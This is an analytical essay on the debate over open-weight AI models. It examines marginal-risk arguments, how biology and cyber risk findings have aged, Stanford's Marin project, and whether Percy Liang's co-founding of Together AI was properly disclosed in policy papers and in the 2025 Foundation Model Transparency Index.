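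*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong about frontier developers in general, rejects the marginal-risk approach as a way of excusing recklessness because others are reckless too. The post first assumed that if three companies were building dangerous AI, each would account for roughly a third of the danger. A commenter showed why this was too simple. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. One company then creates a 72% chance of catastrophe, two create 86.4%, and three create 89.3%, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

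The post's author accepted the correction, but the numbers still support the broader complaint that a release can add only a tiny risk when the total is already appalling. Marginal risk is the right measure of whether blocking one release would make people safer, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable. Only rules that bind all developers can reduce the total.

The two camps were closer by 2024 than these exchanges suggest. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reported that the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding. Its signatories included Seger, as well as Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, who both co-wrote the Kapoor paper.

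### Biology and hacking since 2024

The Stanford group was most confident at the start. A post about the 2023 brief, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, calls the evidence on biological and cyber risks "overstated". For biology, the group relied partly on two later studies, by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI. Neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet at finding information needed for a bioweapon. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the models gave no help, and both studies tested models available by early 2024.

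Models have improved a great deal since then. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are designed to limit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required these safeguards when it released it. Claude Opus 4 is closed, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open models as rapidly catching up with closed ones. It is no longer safe to assume that an open model offers a would-be attacker little more than Wikipedia does. This doesn't establish how much more it offers, and the difficulty of laboratory work, which the Stanford group stressed, still provides some protection.

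The cyber finding has a similar weakness, because it depends on the assumption that defenders would have better tools than attackers. Defenders who can pay for the best closed models may keep some advantage, but it shrinks as open models catch up. The low rating from 2024 thus applies to the Llama 2 generation, and an analyst would have to repeat the six steps for current models. Kapoor and colleagues warned in their blog post that low marginal risk at the time did not guarantee low marginal risk in the future.

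Developers now make such comparisons themselves. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI concluded that it wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the baseline for this comparison keeps changing, and that OpenAI judged the risk without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

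### Liang's later position and Marin

In an autumn 2024 interview with Air Street Press, Liang went further than the joint papers, saying that there was no trade-off between openness and safety and that openness was "essential for safety". Liang argued that open weights allow safety research that might not otherwise happen, that outsiders can audit open systems, and that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Liang added that testers routinely break the safeguards on closed models within hours.

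These are good reasons to value openness, but they don't remove the trade-off, which the 2024 paper Liang co-wrote had found for sexual imagery. Liang also said that people who believe the most catastrophic predictions "just shouldn't build models at all". Seger and colleagues had already described a middle option, in which developers keep building but withhold the weights of the riskiest models.

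The auditing argument also supports releasing more than a model's weights. Liang told Air Street Press that models such as Llama 3 don't meet the stricter definition of open source. Without the training data, outsiders can't tell whether a model saw the test questions in training, in which case its score may reflect memory more than ability. Liang cited a study of 30 major models in which only nine came with enough information to check. Liang also said that GPT-4 solved older problems from a programming contest perfectly but scored zero on newer ones.

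Liang wants open models to be developed like Linux, the operating system that many companies and volunteers maintain together. Marin is an attempt to do this. The project began at CRFM, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). In *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) describe it as an "open lab" that shares the whole process behind a model, including its code and data. Marin invites anyone to contribute and promises to publish its experiments in real time, mistakes included.

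Marin released a model with 8 billion weights in May 2025 and trained one with 32 billion that summer. On most days a single person kept the larger run going, which is encouraging for small teams. But Marin trained on Google's chips. A large training run needs a lot of expensive hardware at once, so somebody has to fund it, whereas Linux's volunteers can write code on their own computers.

A conversation with Liang about this kind of work prompted an April 2026 Interconnects essay, *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*. It predicts that a group of companies will eventually fund a shared set of open models. Nvidia has begun something similar with its Nemotron Coalition, but the essay treats a consortium as the only stable long-term way to pay for open models near the frontier.

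## Do the commercial ties influence the research, and are they disclosed?

Liang has a conflict of interest when writing about rules for open models, because Together AI earns money by running them. The two main policy documents that Liang co-wrote, from December 2023 and February 2024, identify Liang only by Stanford posts. A 2025 CRFM study of AI companies discloses Liang's role at Together AI. Nothing in these documents suggests that the company changed a finding, and some of their findings are inconvenient for anyone who sells access to open models.

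A conflict of interest exists when a second interest could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Liang's two roles create one, but showing that the research is biased would take other evidence, such as a suppressed result or an easier test for an ally.

### What the company gains from open release

Together AI needs other firms to keep publishing weights. Together AI's *The frontier is open* credits open-source AI with drawing "a fast growing and increasingly diverse array of companies" to the company's cloud. If a law made developers liable for whatever people did with their models, some would stop publishing weights, and Together AI would have fewer new models to host. The damage would be limited because the company also rents out GPU clusters. A rule that kept weights from the public but let approved hosts run them could help Together AI, because customers could no longer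 run those models themselves.

The December 2023 brief concerns the company more directly. Bommasani and colleagues first name Together AI in a list of developers that "frequently release models openly". They name it again, alongside EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, when they argue that developers who publish their training data face a greater risk of lawsuits, and they link to the company's announcement of RedPajama, the dataset that Liang helped build. They end by asking governments to consult the open-model community, which by their own account includes Together AI, and to give "due consideration" to its interests. The argument about lawsuits is reasonable whoever makes it, but a policymaker would want to know that one of the brief's ten authors had co-founded Together AI.

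Shares are the most obvious way for a company to influence a founder's research, though Together AI's funding announcements don't say how much Liang or Ré holds. Donated computing is another. Hazy Research wrote that it could not have built its megakernels without Together AI's GPUs, and a lab in that position might hesitate to publish something that annoyed the donor. People with posts at both organisations might also steer the lab towards questions the company wants answered.

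Commercial ties could more plausibly affect which questions Hazy Research studies than the results it reports. Anyone with the right chip can rerun a kernel and time it, so a false speed claim wouldn't last long. Together AI's needs could still explain why a lab works on faster inference instead of a problem that doesn't matter to companies that host models. But Ré's lab released FlashAttention before Together AI existed, so the company didn't create its interest in the subject.

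Influence can also run the other way, as the university can give the company credibility. Tech Brew (2024) introduced the group's article in *Science* as the work of "researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI", although four of its ten authors worked or studied elsewhere when they wrote the brief of the same title. Readers are likely to give an argument more weight when it comes from Stanford than from a company that hosts open models.

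### What each document discloses

| Document | How it identifies Liang | Reference to Together AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, policy brief, December 2023 | Director of CRFM, senior fellow at HAI and associate professor | Names it twice as an open developer |
| Kapoor and colleagues, paper, February 2024 | Stanford | Names it as an example of a model host |
| RedPajama paper, 2024 | Stanford and Together AI | Gives it as the affiliation of 13 of the 19 authors |
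| Transparency Index, 2025 | Stanford on the first page, co-founder of Together AI in a conflict statement near the end | Dates Liang's role from July 2022 |
| Liang, speaker biography, April 2026 | Professor at Stanford, co-founder of Together AI and Simile AI | Names it as a company Liang co-founded |
| Stanford HAI, staff profile | Stanford posts only | None |
| Stanford CRFM, supporters page | Does not mention Liang | Thanks it for computing |

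The technical paper listed both affiliations, while the policy documents listed only Stanford. The Transparency Index dates Liang's company role from July 2022, before either policy document came out.

In the February 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues list Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face as employers of three co-authors, so a reader can see that some of the group worked for firms with a stake in openness. Liang had co-founded Together AI, another such firm, but is listed only under Stanford. The acknowledgements name three sources of money, a Schmidt Futures programme, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and a Stanford HAI grant, but don't mention Liang's role at the company. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference that July as *Position* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The conference's web listing gives the 25 names and an abstract, but no affiliations.

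Affiliation lines normally record where people work, so a founder who doesn't manage the company could reasonably leave it out. The company had also publicly named its founders in May 2023. We therefore can't infer anyone's motives from the omission, but it did leave readers, including officials, without useful information. Kapoor and colleagues linked the paper to NTIA's inquiry in a blog post presenting it.

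The paper's own advice supports disclosing such ties. Kapoor and colleagues ask government funders to keep research on the risks of open models "appropriately independent from the interests of foundation model developers". Together AI was one of those developers, according to the brief that many of the same people had written two months earlier. Disclosing Liang's role in the acknowledgements would have taken one sentence and let officials take it into account.

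CRFM disclosed its ties much better in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they tell the public, and Liang is one of its eight authors. Its conflict-of-interest section covers each author in turn. For Liang, it lists a postdoctoral post at Google from 2011 to 2012, consulting for Microsoft from 2018 to 2023, and the Together AI role. Wan and colleagues explain that they deliberately defined conflicts broadly, which is why the section includes a company they did not score. They also disclose that CRFM and HAI have partnerships with Google and IBM, both of which they scored. The section gives no shareholdings. A note on the first page reports that another author moved to Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

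### The Transparency Index as a test of favouritism

Readers can look for bias in the Index's results instead of relying on the researchers' backgrounds. The Index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions on topics such as training data, computing, risk testing and how people use the model, with one point for each adequate disclosure.

Wan and colleagues did not score Together AI, so it can't have received an inflated score. They contacted 23 developers, chosen for the prominence of their models and for variety in company type, kind of model and region. Seven submitted reports about themselves, and the team compiled reports on six more. Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten that did not take part, and Together AI is not among the nine. They excluded companies that had not released a foundation model in 2025.

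A biased team could still have scored open developers too generously as a group, because a company that hosts open models benefits if the public sees their developers as trustworthy. At first glance, the scores are consistent with such bias, since the five companies whose flagship models have open weights average 50 points out of 100 and the eight with closed flagships average about 35.

IBM and AI21 Labs account for the open developers' whole lead over the closed group. They average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, which is below the closed group. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the three low scorers, which they count among the most influential open developers, are relatively opaque, and they stress that publishing weights doesn't make a company transparent.

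This result also weakens an argument that Liang helped make. In the 2023 brief, Bommasani and colleagues used the first edition of the Index as evidence for openness, reporting that open developers scored 20 points higher on average. Two years later the gap was about 15 points and came entirely from two companies. A team that wanted to promote open models could have emphasized the average and said little about Meta.

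The choice of questions deserves as much suspicion as the scoring, because it can also favour one side. One of the 100 questions is whether the company has released its weights, but removing it would cut the gap by only one point. Others give companies points for releasing code or letting outsiders examine the training data, which suits the fully open development that Liang prefers. Closed companies can still do well. Writer, which keeps its flagship model's weights private, came second with 72.

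Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team compiled, partly because they could disclose information that outsiders couldn't find. The team compiled the reports on DeepSeek and Alibaba, which may partly explain their low scores. Meta scored only 31 even though it wrote its own report.

Several checks limited how far one author's preferences could move a score. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Each company could then see and contest its scores, which rose by almost ten points on average during this stage. However, both scorers came from the same team. The outside review also overlapped with Liang's other work, since three of the five advisory board members (Daniel Ho, Arvind Narayanan and Rumman Chowdhury) had co-written the 2024 paper on open models with him.

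The tie to IBM raises a more serious question than the tie to Together AI. IBM, a partner of CRFM and HAI, scored 95 points, up from 64 the year before and the highest score in the Index's history. But Google is also a partner, and it scored 41, almost exactly the average. IBM's score also has an ordinary explanation. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM answered six questions that no other company answered adequately, and wrote almost all its disclosures in the format of the team's examples. The team published the full criteria, so outsiders can compare them with IBM's answers. Such checks are better evidence than the team's own assertion that the partnerships had no effect on the scores.

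### The policy work

The Index provides little evidence about whether commercial ties influence the papers on open models, where Together AI's interest is strongest. Those papers argue for a position instead of scoring companies against fixed questions, which leaves more room for an author's preferences.

Liang's co-authors are some protection against this. Twenty of the 25 people who wrote the 2024 paper worked outside Stanford, and none listed Together AI as an employer. But the group was less neutral on openness. Seven of the 25 worked for EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla AI or the Open Source Initiative, all of which build, distribute or promote open models or software. The co-authors' agreement is therefore good evidence that Together AI didn't control the paper, but weaker evidence that people with no stake in openness would have reached the same conclusions.

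Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators had added considerably to the harm from fake sexual images. This finding also counts against undue influence, since advocates for a company's interest might have played it down. But accepting it would do little harm to a model host's business, because the paper's proposed remedies would let developers go on publishing weights.

If the company's interest affected the argument, it most likely affected the burden of proof. In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues describe the benefits of open models as "clear" and the weakness of the evidence for harm as "striking". The longer paper, published two months later, included the caveat that the economic benefits were largely undocumented, so policymakers got the more favourable account first. One innocent explanation is that short briefs for busy officials tend to lose their caveats, and Liang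 also co-wrote the paper that restored them.

CRFM's mix of funders gives it some independence from any one company. It lists Google, the McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Futures and HAI as supporters, and invites other corporations to contribute through HAI's membership programme. OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave the centre credits to use their models, stand to lose customers to open models, so CRFM's backers don't all want the same policy. But having several donors doesn't remove the director's stake in Together. CRFM thanks Together for computing on its supporters page without mentioning there that its director co-founded the company.

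Liang's interest in how developers release models also slightly predates the company. Wan and colleagues cite an article from May 2022, the month before Together AI's founding, in which Liang called for community norms on releasing foundation models. The founders may already have been talking by then, so the date doesn't prove much. But people who believe in open models are more likely to start a company that hosts them, and Liang might well have made the same case without a stake in one. A financial stake could still make someone slower to change their mind, which matters because the group's reassuring findings on biology and hacking are based on models from 2024 and earlier.
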